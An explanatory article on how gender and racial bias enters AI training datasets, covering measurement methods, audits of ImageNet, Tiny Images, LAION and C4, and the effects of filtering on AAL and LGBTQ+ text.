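# Gender and racial bias in AI training datasets: how it is measured, how it leads to discrimination and abuse online, and what reduces it

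## How bias enters a training dataset

Gender and racial bias in AI training datasets means systematic differences in how often, and in what way, the data show people of different genders and races. A training dataset is the collection of examples from which a model learns, which are mostly text for a chatbot and captioned pictures for an image generator. Researchers also call a collection of text a corpus. A model picks up most of its behaviour from these examples, so it can repeat their patterns in what it writes, draws or decides. For example, nurses may appear as women in the data, or dark-skinned people may hardly appear. Whether the model repeats such a pattern, and who is worse off if it does, are separate questions, and the answers vary a good deal between applications.

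### From web pages to a dataset

Most large datasets begin as a web crawl, which is a bulk copy of public web pages. The best-known crawls come from the foundation Common Crawl, whose November 2026 archive holds 2.2 billion pages. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) lists open text datasets that developers have extracted from these archives, including C4, The Pile and FineWeb, and traces the web portions of the GPT and Llama models' training data to the same source. It also points out that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched. The first selection therefore happens before any model developer has looked at the data.

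After that, most of the work is removing documents. Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, is a useful example because its developers published every stage. They started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl archives (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). They first dropped sites on a blocklist of spam and adult content, then documents that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols. Next, they used a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to remove everything it did not recognise as English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion.

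The team then sorted the remaining documents by topic and gave each a quality score. The score came from a classifier trained to distinguish examples of good text, mostly chatbot conversations and answers to questions, from ordinary web text. Higher-scoring documents could appear several times in the training mix. In the team's example, the bottom 40% are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. The final mix contained about 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one in eighty of those at the start.

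Much of this is routine cleanup. For example, two thirds of the documents that reached the first round of deduplication were exact copies of others. But a quality score also reflects a judgement about whose writing is worth learning from, and some developers make that judgement more directly. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline with one classifier that looks for content the developers' policy prohibits, and other models that score each document on qualities such as factual accuracy and grammatical correctness. A grammar score could plausibly mark down African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans use, but this has to be measured for each filter.

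Developers build image datasets in a similar way. The crawler collects each picture along with the text that the web page attaches to it, which serves as the caption. Developers then often filter the pairs with CLIP, a family of models that turn images and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that similar things have embeddings that are close together. They discard a pair if the embeddings of the picture and its caption are too far apart. For narrower tasks, people label the data by hand, marking each face as smiling or not, or each post as toxic or not, and a classifier learns to reproduce their labels.

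Bias can enter a language model in either of the two broad stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, and can pick up bias from the crawled text it learns from. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion that its developers had selected or synthesised to improve skills such as mathematics and coding. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, using example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks that reward success. At this stage, bias can come from the answers and preferences that people and other models supply.

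### Four kinds of bias

"Biased data" can refer to several different defects, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with a hypothetical example. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She adds pictures of women until the dataset has equal numbers of both, and the detector improves. Her colleague trains a model on job candidates' data and ratings from human assessors, and it rarely recommends women. He also adds more women to his dataset, but the model doesn't improve, because the assessors rated women lower and the new examples repeat that pattern.

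The table sets out four defects that recur in the research.

| Kind of bias | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Under-representation | A group appears in the data less often than in a stated reference population | Women are half of a product's users but a fifth of the faces in its training data |
| Stereotyped association | A group appears together with certain words, roles or images more often than chance would give | "Nurse" occurs mostly near "she" |
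| Label bias | The people or programs that annotate the data judge groups differently | Annotators call a tweet in AAL offensive and pass the same thought in standard English |
| Removal by filters | A pretraining filter, meaning a word list or classifier that removes material before training, discards more of one group's material | A blocklist aimed at pornography also removes a lesbian support forum |

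*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that crowdworkers labelling a widely used hate-speech corpus marked tweets in African American Language (AAL) as offensive nearly twice as often as equivalent tweets in standard English. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that a CLIP filter disproportionately excluded data linked to women, LGBTQ+ identities and non-Western regions.

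Under-representation and stereotyped association are easy to run together, and the arithmetic shows why one should not. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, define a separate measure for each:

- Representation bias is the largest gap between a group's share of the data and a chosen target share.
- Association bias is the largest gap between how often a label (such as "doctor") applies to members of a group and how often it applies to everyone else.

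If a dataset has 500 pictures of men and 500 of women, and the target is an equal split, its representation bias is zero. But if 100 of the men and none of the women are doctors, its association bias is 0.20, the difference between 20% and 0%. A dataset with 800 men and 200 women, where 10% of each group are doctors, has no association bias, but its representation bias is 0.30 because men make up 80% of the pictures instead of 50%. Counting only the men and women in each dataset would therefore miss the lack of female doctors in the first.

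For text, Zhang and colleagues measure association with pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two things occur together than they would if they were independent:

PMI(group, trait) = log [ P(group, trait) / ( P(group) × P(trait) ) ]

Men appear in 50% of the pictures in the balanced dataset and doctors in 10%, so male doctors would appear in 5% if gender and occupation were independent. They appear in 10%, twice as many, which gives a pointwise mutual information (PMI) of log 2, or about 0.69. A PMI of zero would mean no association.

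Label bias can survive when both of these measures are zero. If the dataset had 50 male and 50 female doctors, and annotators rated the women less competent on the same evidence, a model would still learn the difference. Removal by filters is slightly different because it is a cause of bias. A filter that discards a group's material in every context leads to under-representation, while one that discards only some of the contexts in which the group appears can leave a stereotype. To show that the filter was responsible, an auditor needs access to the unfiltered data to compare with what remains.

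### What would an unbiased dataset match?

A group is under-represented only relative to some target, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues leave the target open in their formula because the desirable one may depend on the context. Calling a dataset "representative" does not specify the target either. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) reviewed how researchers use the word and found two conflicting meanings. A representative sample can be a miniature of the population, with every group at its true share, or it can provide coverage, with enough examples of every group whatever its share. A minority that makes up 5% of the population also makes up 5% of a miniature, and Suresh and Guttag note that a model trained on such a sample may still work less well for that minority because the sample contains few examples of it.

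Whether a dataset over-represents or under-represents women depends on the benchmark. In the 2025 figures of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, women held 27.5% of jobs in computer and mathematical occupations (1.84 million of 6.71 million) and 47.1% of all jobs. If women made up 47% of the computing workers pictured in a dataset, that share would be almost 20 percentage points above their actual share of those occupations, about equal to their share of all jobs, and three points below an equal split.

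The targets can be further apart for race. Nizam and Davis (2026, *Who Defines Fairness?*) built a system that lets users of an image generator choose the demographic mix it should aim for. In their example, a language model looks up the make-up of the medical profession and returns 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. If these are US figures, they can be compared with Black workers' 12.7% share of all US employment in 2025. Equal shares for the four groups would be 25% each. The target for Black doctors could therefore range from 5.8% to 25%, more than a fourfold difference, depending on which standard is considered correct.

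Matching an occupation's actual demographics keeps a model accurate, which matters if people ask it about the world, but the data may then reproduce existing inequality. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias. Their example is an image search for "CEO" in 2018, when women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies and a perfect sample would have returned almost only men. Google changed its results to show more women, and Suresh and Guttag think the people affected should make such decisions, even if the results depart from accurate data. Equal shares avoid treating any group as the default when a request names none, but someone still has to choose the groups, and that choice determines each group's share. Each gets a quarter with four racial categories, and about a sixth with the six skin types that Nizam and Davis use when they lack reliable statistics.

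Even a deliberately balanced dataset can be found biased when it is compared with a different target. WinoBias, a set of sentences for testing whether language models link jobs to genders, gives each of its 40 occupations the same weight so that common jobs do not dominate the result. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the US labour force and recorded a "significant representativeness bias". WinoBias is balanced across occupations, but it does not reflect how many people work in each one. A finding of under-representation is therefore hard to check, and easy to misread, if it leaves out the reference population.

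### Which groups, and who decides who belongs to them

A dataset can be balanced by gender and by race but not by the combination of the two. For example, a dataset of 500 Black men and 500 white women is evenly split on each attribute but contains no Black women. Researchers call a group defined by two or more attributes an intersectional group. Bano and Zowghi (2026) warn that a system can look fair on each attribute separately and still disadvantage people in intersectional groups.

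Balancing a dataset across several attributes is hard because each added attribute splits the images into smaller groups. Two genders, four racial categories and three age bands make 24 combinations, so 300 pictures of plumbers would leave about a dozen for each even if they divided evenly. In 2020, Yang and colleagues tried to balance the people in ImageNet, a standard image dataset. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard report that the team could balance only one attribute at a time, because the sub-categories would otherwise run out of pictures.

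The gender and race labels on photographs from the web are usually guesses that an annotator or a classifier made from the picture, without asking the person in it. This is why careful papers write "perceived gender" and "perceived race". Nizam and Davis decline to infer race from faces, arguing that racial categories depend on social context and that appearance is not a reliable guide to them. They measure skin tone instead.

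Perceived gender or race is sometimes the right thing to measure, since people who discriminate also act on what they perceive, but it is a poor substitute for identity. An annotation scheme with two genders cannot record non-binary people, even if the dataset includes them, and a classifier that makes more mistakes on some faces than on others will distort the counts used to measure imbalance.

### From the data to a person

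Researchers usually sort the resulting harms into two types. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans a group or makes it invisible. Allocative harm occurs when a group loses out on a job, a loan, a service or another resource. Suresh and Guttag use the example of a search engine that shows more advertisements about criminal records when somebody searches for African American names. The stereotype is a representational harm even if no lender sees the advertisement, and the harm becomes allocative if a lender sees it and turns an applicant down.

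Technology-facilitated violence is harder to fit into this scheme. The term covers harassment, threats, sexual abuse and stalking that people carry out, or make worse, with digital tools, for example by generating a fake nude of a colleague. Training data may help explain why a model can produce such an image and whose bodies it renders most readily, but a person chooses the victim and a company has decided what the tool will allow.

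Bias in a dataset can pass to a model, then to a product and the people it affects, but it can be stopped at any step. A skewed dataset may barely change a model's error rates. A biased model may sit behind a guardrail, a separate model or rule that blocks certain requests or outputs. A product can also discriminate even if its data were sound, because somebody used it for a purpose it did not suit. Bano and Zowghi reviewed reported AI incidents by hand and found that almost half involved a problem of diversity or inclusion. They traced the harms to training data that lacked diversity and to neglect during design, development and deployment.

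Each step from biased data to harm needs its own evidence. Counting the faces in a dataset shows what the data contain. To learn whether that content causes a model's errors, researchers have to change the data, retrain the model and see whether the errors change. They have to test the product in use to learn whether the errors reach people, and they need information about real applicants, users or victims to learn what harm the errors do.

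## What audits of image datasets have found

Public criticism of how image datasets describe people grew rapidly in 2019, beginning with the labels in ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs sorted into 21,841 categories. Developers had trained image-recognition models on ImageNet for a decade, and many people date the start of modern AI to the 2012 result of a competition based on 1,000 of its categories.

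### Slurs as labels in ImageNet and Tiny Images

About 2,800 of ImageNet's categories were for people. Kate Crawford, who researches the social effects of AI, and the artist Trevor Paglen examined them in *Excavating AI*. Some were ordinary, such as cheerleader and scuba diver, but others were insults or racial slurs. A photograph of a woman smiling in a bikini was labelled "slattern, slut, slovenly woman, trollop", and one of a child in sunglasses was labelled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person". To show what a model would learn from these labels, Crawford and Paglen trained one on the person categories alone and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, where visitors could upload a photograph and see how the model classified it. Roulette is not evidence about products in use, because developers who say they trained on ImageNet usually mean the 1,000 competition categories, and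 only three of those are people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player).

The labels came from WordNet, a database of English words that Princeton University developed in the 1980s. ImageNet's makers used its nouns as categories, searched the web for pictures of each one, and paid crowdworkers to confirm that the pictures matched. They had removed the nouns that WordNet's definitions marked as offensive, but many slurs weren't marked. Other categories can't be judged reliably from a photograph, such as whether someone is a philanthropist or Bahamian. A search engine still returns pictures for these categories, usually the most distinctive ones, such as people in traditional Bahamian costume. Crowdworkers tend to confirm that such pictures match, so a category with no visible basis can fill up with stereotypes.

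ImageNet's makers had disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019, according to its website, some months before ImageNet Roulette drew public attention. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) then proposed a way to fix the person categories. Twelve graduate students marked the categories that were offensive in themselves and those, such as religions, that might offend if a model applied them to the wrong person. The 1,593 categories they marked, out of 2,832, held about half of the person images. Crowdworkers rated how easily each remaining category brought a picture to mind, and only 158 scored at least 4 out of 5. Yang and colleagues recommended that developers train only on those 158.

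The ImageNet team eventually deleted 2,702 categories, by its own count, but *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) found that old copies stayed in circulation. Crawford and Paglen welcomed the plan as a first step, but in a statement printed by The Art Newspaper (2019) they signalled doubts about how far "technical de-biasing" could resolve the deeper problems.

Another dataset, 80 Million Tiny Images, took its labels automatically from WordNet. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, reported that its categories included racist and misogynistic slurs. Nearly 2,000 images were labelled with the N-word, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, and others had labels such as "rape suspect" and "child molester". The makers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and New York University, withdrew the whole dataset rather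 than attempt a repair like ImageNet's. They apologised and asked other researchers to delete their copies. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), they explained that the dataset was too large, and its images too small (32 by 32 pixels), for people to check by eye. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) adds that nobody had established by consensus what the images showed, so the accuracy of many ordinary labels was also unknown.

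Prabhu and Birhane also found voyeuristic pictures taken without the subject's consent in ImageNet categories such as "bikini" and "brassiere". They could easily identify the people in them with commercial reverse image search. Most were women, and they included teachers, medical professionals and professors. The pictures expose these women whether or not a model is trained on them. These categories belong to the competition set, which was not affected when person categories were deleted from ImageNet.

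*Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, had proposed a remedy in which the makers of a dataset publish detailed, standardised information on how they collected it, so that other developers can judge whether it suits their purpose. Users of Tiny Images could have learned from a datasheet that an automated procedure had assigned the labels, but they would not have learned about the slurs unless the makers had looked for them. The datasets that came next were far too large for anyone to look through.

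### Pornography and hate in LAION's datasets

LAION is a non-profit founded in 2021 to produce open datasets and models. Its LAION-400M dataset consists of 414 million captioned pictures from Common Crawl's web archives, filtered with the CLIP model to remove pictures that matched their captions poorly. The later LAION-5B has 5.86 billion captioned pictures, and Stability AI trained the first versions of its image generator Stable Diffusion on a subset of them. LAION distributes the captions and the pictures' web addresses, and users download the pictures themselves.

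In *Multimodal datasets* (2021), Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe audited LAION-400M soon after its release. They typed ordinary words into LAION's search page. "Asian", "Indian", "Aunty", "Mummy", "Latina" and even "big" returned pictures from pornographic websites, some of them showing rape. The searches showed that the dataset contained such material but not how common it was, because the page returned only the closest matches out of hundreds of millions of images. The page used CLIP to find those matches, so CLIP's own associations could have pushed the pornographic pictures to the top.

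To get round this, they took every image-caption pair whose caption contained "Desi" (a word for people of South Asian origin), "Latina" or "nun", and checked whether the caption or web address also contained one of seven terms, among them "porn", "sex", "hot" and "adult". It did in 34% of the "Desi" pairs (11,782 of 34,516), 28% of the "Latina" pairs and 16% of the "nun" pairs. LAION had put the share of unsafe images in the whole dataset at under 1%.

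These shares may well be too high. An adult-sized nun costume would count, and if the search matched parts of words, "photo" would count as "hot". LAION's own image classifier rated 79% of the 11,782 "Desi" matches as unlikely to be unsafe. Birhane and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifier was unreliable, but it could also mean that the word list caught many harmless pictures. They also reported no results for comparison terms, such as words for men or for white women. The audit is good evidence that pornography was attached to everyday words for women of colour, but it does not reliably measure how much there was.

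Two years later a larger audit asked whether the problem grew with the dataset. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, in *Into the LAION's Den*, compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. They drew 3.2 million captions from the first and 12.8 million from the second, and ran them through an open-source tool trained to detect misogyny and racism. For each caption the tool estimates the probability that the text is hateful, that it targets particular people, and that it is aggressive. From these scores they defined the Hate Content Rate:

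Hate Content Rate = 100 × (captions scoring above a threshold) / (captions sampled)

When a caption was counted as hateful if any of its three scores exceeded 0.5, the rate was 0.298% for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en. The paper reports that hateful content rose by "nearly 12%", which is a relative increase. The absolute increase was about 0.05 percentage points. Comparing the two rates directly gives a relative increase of 15%. The paper's figure is lower because it is deliberately cautious, comparing the bottom of the larger dataset's confidence interval with the top of the smaller one's.

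The difference is statistically robust, since it held for all three kinds of score and across the files into which LAION splits the data, but size may not be the cause. LAION loosened its CLIP threshold from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger dataset, and Birhane and colleagues suggest that it may also have drawn on lower-quality parts of the crawl. Either change would raise the rate regardless of the dataset's size. The absolute numbers matter more for anyone who trains on the data. Birhane and colleagues estimate that LAION-2B-en contains between 7.9 and 8.6 million such captions, against about 1.2 million in LAION-400M.

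The same audit tested whether LAION's filter for unsafe images would remove hateful captions. The captions were probably hateful for 6.25% of the images the filter flagged and 0.24% of those it passed. Because the filter passed nearly all the images, roughly two thirds of the hateful captions must have got through. Some described sexual violence against women but accompanied innocuous photographs, so a filter that checks only images cannot catch them.

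In 2023 researchers at Stanford University found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at over a thousand images and attributes their presence to LAION's indiscriminate collection. LAION took the dataset down in 2023 and released a cleaned version in 2024. A thousand images in 5.86 billion is about one in six million, so an audit of a million randomly sampled images would probably have found none. Rates such as the Hate Content Rate are unsuitable for this material because each image records the abuse of a real child, however small its share of the dataset.

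### Counting the people in LAION-400M

These audits looked mainly at captions, or at samples of pictures. In October 2025, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, published labels for nearly every person visible in the dataset. They had a copy from September 2022 with 376 million of the pairs, or 91%, because some of the web addresses no longer worked. The labelling went as follows:

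1. A detection model drew a box around each person it found, 277 million in all. One human annotator checked 200 images and judged 82.5% correct. In 10% the model had boxed something that was not a person, and in 7.5% it had missed somebody.
2. The team discarded every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size automatic labels of gender no longer agreed reliably with people's. This left 200 million boxes in 108 million images.
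3. Three models that can describe pictures each labelled the perceived gender in 3 million of the boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The team built a training set of 100,000, nearly all of them boxes on which the three models agreed.
4. For perceived race or ethnicity they used seven categories. They first found images whose captions contained a related word, such as the name of a country, and then kept those on which all three models chose the same category.
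5. They trained one classifier on each set of agreed labels and ran both classifiers on all 200 million boxes.

The gender classifier was right on 97% of the test images that the team had held back, and the race classifier on 87%. Both figures somewhat overstate the classifiers' accuracy, because the test images came from the same pool of clear cases as the training images. On two outside datasets, the gender classifier was right on 95% and 90% of images.

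A more informative check used 648 images that two annotators labelled by hand. For race, the classifier agreed with them at a Cohen's kappa of 0.638, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.654. The classifier is therefore about as consistent with a person as another person is, but people often disagree, especially over who looks White, Latino or Middle Eastern. For gender, the classifier never called someone male whom the annotators called female, or the reverse. Its errors came from assigning a gender when the annotators thought the image was unclear or mixed, sometimes because it relied on the clothing of someone who was mostly hidden.

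The classifiers labelled 42% of the people as men and 35% as women, so men were about 55% of those labelled as either. ImageNet's person categories were more lopsided. An earlier audit by Dulhanty and Wong, which Girrbach and colleagues cite, found that only 31% of the people in them appeared female. In LAION-400M, about 28% of all the boxes were labelled White, roughly four times the share labelled Black, the next largest racial group. More than half of the boxes received no racial label because the picture showed too little to judge, so White people made up over half of the boxes that were labelled.

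To test for stereotyped associations, the team searched the captions for 63 words connected with crime. They compared each group's share of the people in images with matching captions to its share in the whole dataset. A 100% increase would mean the share had doubled.

| People labelled as | Change in share where the caption has a crime word |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
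| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The share of Middle Eastern people is roughly three times as high in images with crime words as in ordinary images. Random labelling errors are unlikely to explain this, since they would shrink the differences between groups. A systematic error could inflate them, though. The race classifier's training pictures were selected partly by their captions, so it may have learned to recognise the setting of news photographs from the Middle East as well as people's appearance.

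A caption that contains a crime word also does not necessarily call the person a criminal. The list includes "suspect" and "terrorist", but also "arrest", "prosecution", "assault" and "battery", so the count could include captions about police officers, lawyers, victims or car batteries. The comparison is with chance, so it does not show whether the captions exaggerate men's share of real crime or reflect it. These caveats do not help a model that learns from the pairs, because it receives each picture and its caption with nothing to indicate who did what.

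The team also used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to find the topics most closely tied to each combination of gender and race. Basketball, football and "assault/injury" ranked high for Black men, "poverty/hunger" and "skin/beauty" for Black women, and weapons and the military for Middle Eastern men. Topics for White people were more generic: ageing and management for men, and pregnancy and flowers for women. A model wrote the descriptions analysed, so some of the associations may come from the model rather than the images. The team checked the descriptions and found few crime words and a generally positive tone, which makes it less likely that the model introduced the negative themes.

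LAION-400M also represents countries unevenly. Captions that name the United States or India go with the most pictures of people, about 600,000 each, while countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia appear less often than their populations would suggest. This is roughly what one would expect, since the dataset selects for English captions, but it means that much of the world appears rarely and is described largely by English speakers.

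### Why captions of women can be both more positive and more hateful

Girrbach and colleagues scored the tone of LAION captions with a tool that uses lists of positive and negative words. Excluding neutral captions, 21% of those for images of women were negative, compared with 33% for images of men. Among racial groups, images of Middle Eastern people had the highest share of negative captions, at 40%. A second tool, a trained classifier, also scored captions for images of women as more positive. The gender results seem to contradict the earlier audits, since misogyny in LAION might be expected to make captions for images of women more negative.

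But sentiment tools don't measure sexualisation. A caption that advertises a woman's body may consist almost entirely of words the tools count as pleasant, such as "beautiful" or "sexy". Men's captions contain more words about crime, which count as negative even when the man pictured is a detective.

An average over all captions mainly reflects ordinary ones, whereas the Hate Content Rate counts only extreme ones. If 0.4% of captions of women and 0.2% of captions of men were hateful, the rate for women would be twice the rate for men, but the hateful captions would barely change the share of negative captions in either group.

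Girrbach and colleagues checked this directly by running the hate-speech tool from the 2023 audit on the full dataset. Captions of women scored higher than captions of men at every threshold, and much of the highest-scoring content was sexual. The captions are therefore more positive about women than men on average, but also more often hateful toward women at the extreme. The hate-speech comparison is somewhat uneven because the tool was trained on data about hatred of women and immigrants, so it would probably miss contempt for men.

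### Audits from 2026

Two audits published in 2026 examined later versions of LAION's data. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) studied the cleaned 2024 release. They sampled a million web addresses, of which only 46% still led to the right picture, and found 79,902 faces large enough to analyse. They then estimated each person's age, gender and race with two separate programs, FairFace and DeepFace.

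Both programs found more men than women, a White share of 50% to 60%, and a concentration of people aged 20 to 39, but the male share was 57% to 61% with FairFace and over 70% with DeepFace. The paper gives a margin of error of about half a percentage point, which covers only sampling error. The gap between the programs is about twenty times larger, so the choice of program creates far more uncertainty than sampling does. The programs also gave opposite results on whether there were more or fewer Black women than the separate shares of women and of Black people would imply.

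The programs did agree on how gender varied with age. Women were over-represented among younger people and men among older people, with the crossover at age 30 according to FairFace and 40 according to DeepFace. Middle-aged and older women were therefore under-represented. The multilingual part of the dataset was slightly more varied by race and age than the English part, but had an even higher share of men.

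Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also ran a program that classifies facial expressions, and found anger associated with men and happiness with women. This result is harder to interpret because the program is right only about two thirds of the time on its own test set, and it was trained on internet photographs that may contain the same stereotype. If it tends to label men's faces as angry, it would find this association even in a dataset that doesn't have it.

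The second audit examined the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a model LAION built to score how attractive a picture is. LAION used it to select the images on which Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion. Taylor and colleagues compared the captions of pictures scoring at least 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality, with those of the 1.2 billion pictures scoring at least 4.5. Of all the identity terms they tested, "woman" and "women" were the most over-represented in the top group, with 15,706 captions. Pictures whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were more likely to score below 6.5. The top group had 102 captions with "gay", 20 with "lesbian", nine with "transgender" and none with "non-binary".

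*Who's in and who's out?* found the opposite for women with a CLIP filter, which discarded data linked to women at a higher rate. The share of women in a dataset can therefore depend on which filters its developers chose. Including more women is not obviously an improvement when the filter that adds them selects pictures for their looks. Taylor and colleagues compare that filter's preferences to the male gaze in Western art.

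They also ran the predictor on 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. None of the 6,191 from the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania scored 6.5 or higher, nor did any of the 13,054 from Islamic art. Part of the reason may be that the predictor gives flat, realistic pictures higher scores than photographs of objects, since European sculpture also scored badly. But its scoring pattern comes from the ratings it was trained on, which were mostly given by English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

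### The objection to labelling people by machine

Nearly all the recent findings rely on programs that assign gender and race from appearance, which is close to what critics objected to in ImageNet. Luccioni and Crawford use the term "automated essentialism" for this practice of sorting human identity into fixed categories by looks alone. They consider it the fundamental ethical problem with such datasets, and more accurate labels would not solve it, because the objection is to the categories.

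In work by Yang and colleagues, the makers of ImageNet had crowdworkers label the gender, skin colour and age of people in its pictures. The team used human labellers partly because a face detector that works best on one group would distort the count. They decided not to release the individual labels, and planned instead a tool that would let users filter a category to reach a chosen demographic mix.

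Girrbach and colleagues accept much of the criticism of labelling people by race and gender. They write that race has no basis in genetic variation, that their categories mix skin colour with geography, and that leaving out non-binary people contributes to their erasure from AI datasets. They argue that models learn stereotypes from appearance, so tracing those stereotypes to the data requires measuring appearance. Their labels record how people would probably perceive someone, and the team uses them only for statistics about groups. The team used classifiers because people could not label 200 million bounding boxes by hand. It shares the classifiers and the gender and race labels only on request, under terms of use, and rules out surveillance and profiling.

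Race and gender labels can be useful for auditing a dataset even if they are wrong about some individuals. They could reveal, for example, that Middle Eastern men appear next to words about crime. But a classifier that sorts people by race is also useful for surveillance, whatever its makers intend, and terms of use offer little protection once copies exist.

A classifier that relies on clothing to judge gender may label a woman in overalls as a man. An audit using those labels would then undercount women in manual jobs and overstate how strongly the dataset ties those jobs to men. The best check would be to compare the labels with how the people in the pictures describe themselves, which Dominguez-Catena and colleagues recommend for future work, but that information is rarely available for photographs taken from the web.

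### What closed datasets disclose

Anyone can inspect the datasets in these audits, but many of the most widely used image models were trained on datasets that outsiders can't inspect. Prabhu and Birhane complained in 2020 that Google had built influential research on JFT-300M, a collection of more than 300 million images, without even explaining what the letters stood for. OpenAI mentioned a crawl of "a handful of websites" and some existing datasets when it described the data behind the original CLIP. Outsiders learned how OpenAI had put the captions together only from a reply that one of the dataset's creators posted on a software forum. In 2023 Birhane and colleagues listed Google's ALIGN and JFT-5B and OpenAI's WebImageText among the datasets closed to independent audit.

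Stability AI also began to disclose less about its training data. It said that early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION's data, but it described the training data for Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in 2024, only as "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". Taylor and colleagues suggest that the scrutiny of LAION, which included copyright lawsuits as well as the audits, may be a reason for the secrecy. If so, developers can avoid such scrutiny by publishing less, and LAION's reputation is poor partly because outsiders could examine its data.

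Companies can audit their own data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, for example, labelled gender and occupation in a billion image-text pairs from WebLI, an internal Google dataset. But according to Girrbach and colleagues, Alabdulmohsin's team released neither the labels nor enough detail for others to reproduce them. Without access to the data, outsiders can only compare the trained models. Girrbach and colleagues report that Al Sahili and colleagues tested OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is closed, against a model of the same size trained on LAION-400M. The LAION model had the stronger gender bias and OpenAI's the stronger racial bias. This gives no reason to assume that OpenAI's dataset was less biased, but nobody outside the company can trace the racial bias to particular images or captions.

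## What text datasets contain and what filters remove

A text dataset can under-represent a group by containing few pages about its members or few pages written by them. Auditors check the first by counting names and identity terms such as "lesbian". The second is harder to check because web pages rarely state the author's race or gender, so auditors usually look at which variety of English the page is written in. Filters change both measures, sometimes in opposite directions.

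### How developers filter text

The simplest filter discards any page that contains a word on a list. The best-known list is the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", often called the Shutterstock list, which began as a way to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. Some developers also block whole websites. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a list of about 3.7 million adult web addresses, the kind of list schools use to control internet access. This list can also block social networks where users may post adult material, which removes everything else people write there.

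A toxicity classifier is trained on comments that people have labelled. It estimates the probability that a text is toxic, and the developer discards texts that score above a chosen threshold. Unlike a word list, it can in principle distinguish an insult from a news report that quotes one, but it also learns any bias in the labels.

Quality filters, which don't check for harm, usually keep the pages that most resemble text the developer considers good, as with Olmo 3. For GPT-3, OpenAI's examples of good text were Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. Some newer filters instead use a language model to rate pages, for example on how educational they are.

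### The C4 audit of 2021

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is English text that Google extracted from the April 2019 Common Crawl archive and used to train its T5 models. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared versions of C4 filtered with and without the Shutterstock word list to see what the list had removed. The archive held 1.1 billion English pages. Rules such as those on punctuation and length cut these to 395 million, and the word list cut them further to 365 million.

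The list removed about 8% of the remaining pages but 21% of the text, so the pages it removed were on average roughly three times as long as those it left. This is expected because a single listed word is enough to discard a page, and a longer page is more likely to contain one.

Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 of these pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics.

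The team then searched for 22 kinds of identity term and used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to measure how strongly each was associated with removal. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the strongest association, well ahead of terms for race and ethnicity. In a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% and 36% respectively were inoffensive or non-sexual, and several discussed same-sex marriage or dating. The sample is small, but most of its pages were the kind of material the list was meant to remove.

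To study authorship, the team used a classifier that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets and US census data on race and ethnicity. It estimates how closely a text resembles tweets associated with different groups, and the team assigned each page to the variety of English with the highest probability. The word list had removed 42% of the pages in African American Language (AAL) and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of pages were in white-aligned English and 0.07% were in AAL.

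In their audit, Dodge and colleagues also examined how C4 describes ethnic groups. In paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish", 73.2% of the words with a positive or negative tone were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera's. A question-answering model built on T5 showed a similar bias when it had to choose, for example, whether an Arab or a Jewish woman was the bad driver. The researchers note that they had not shown that the text caused the model's bias.

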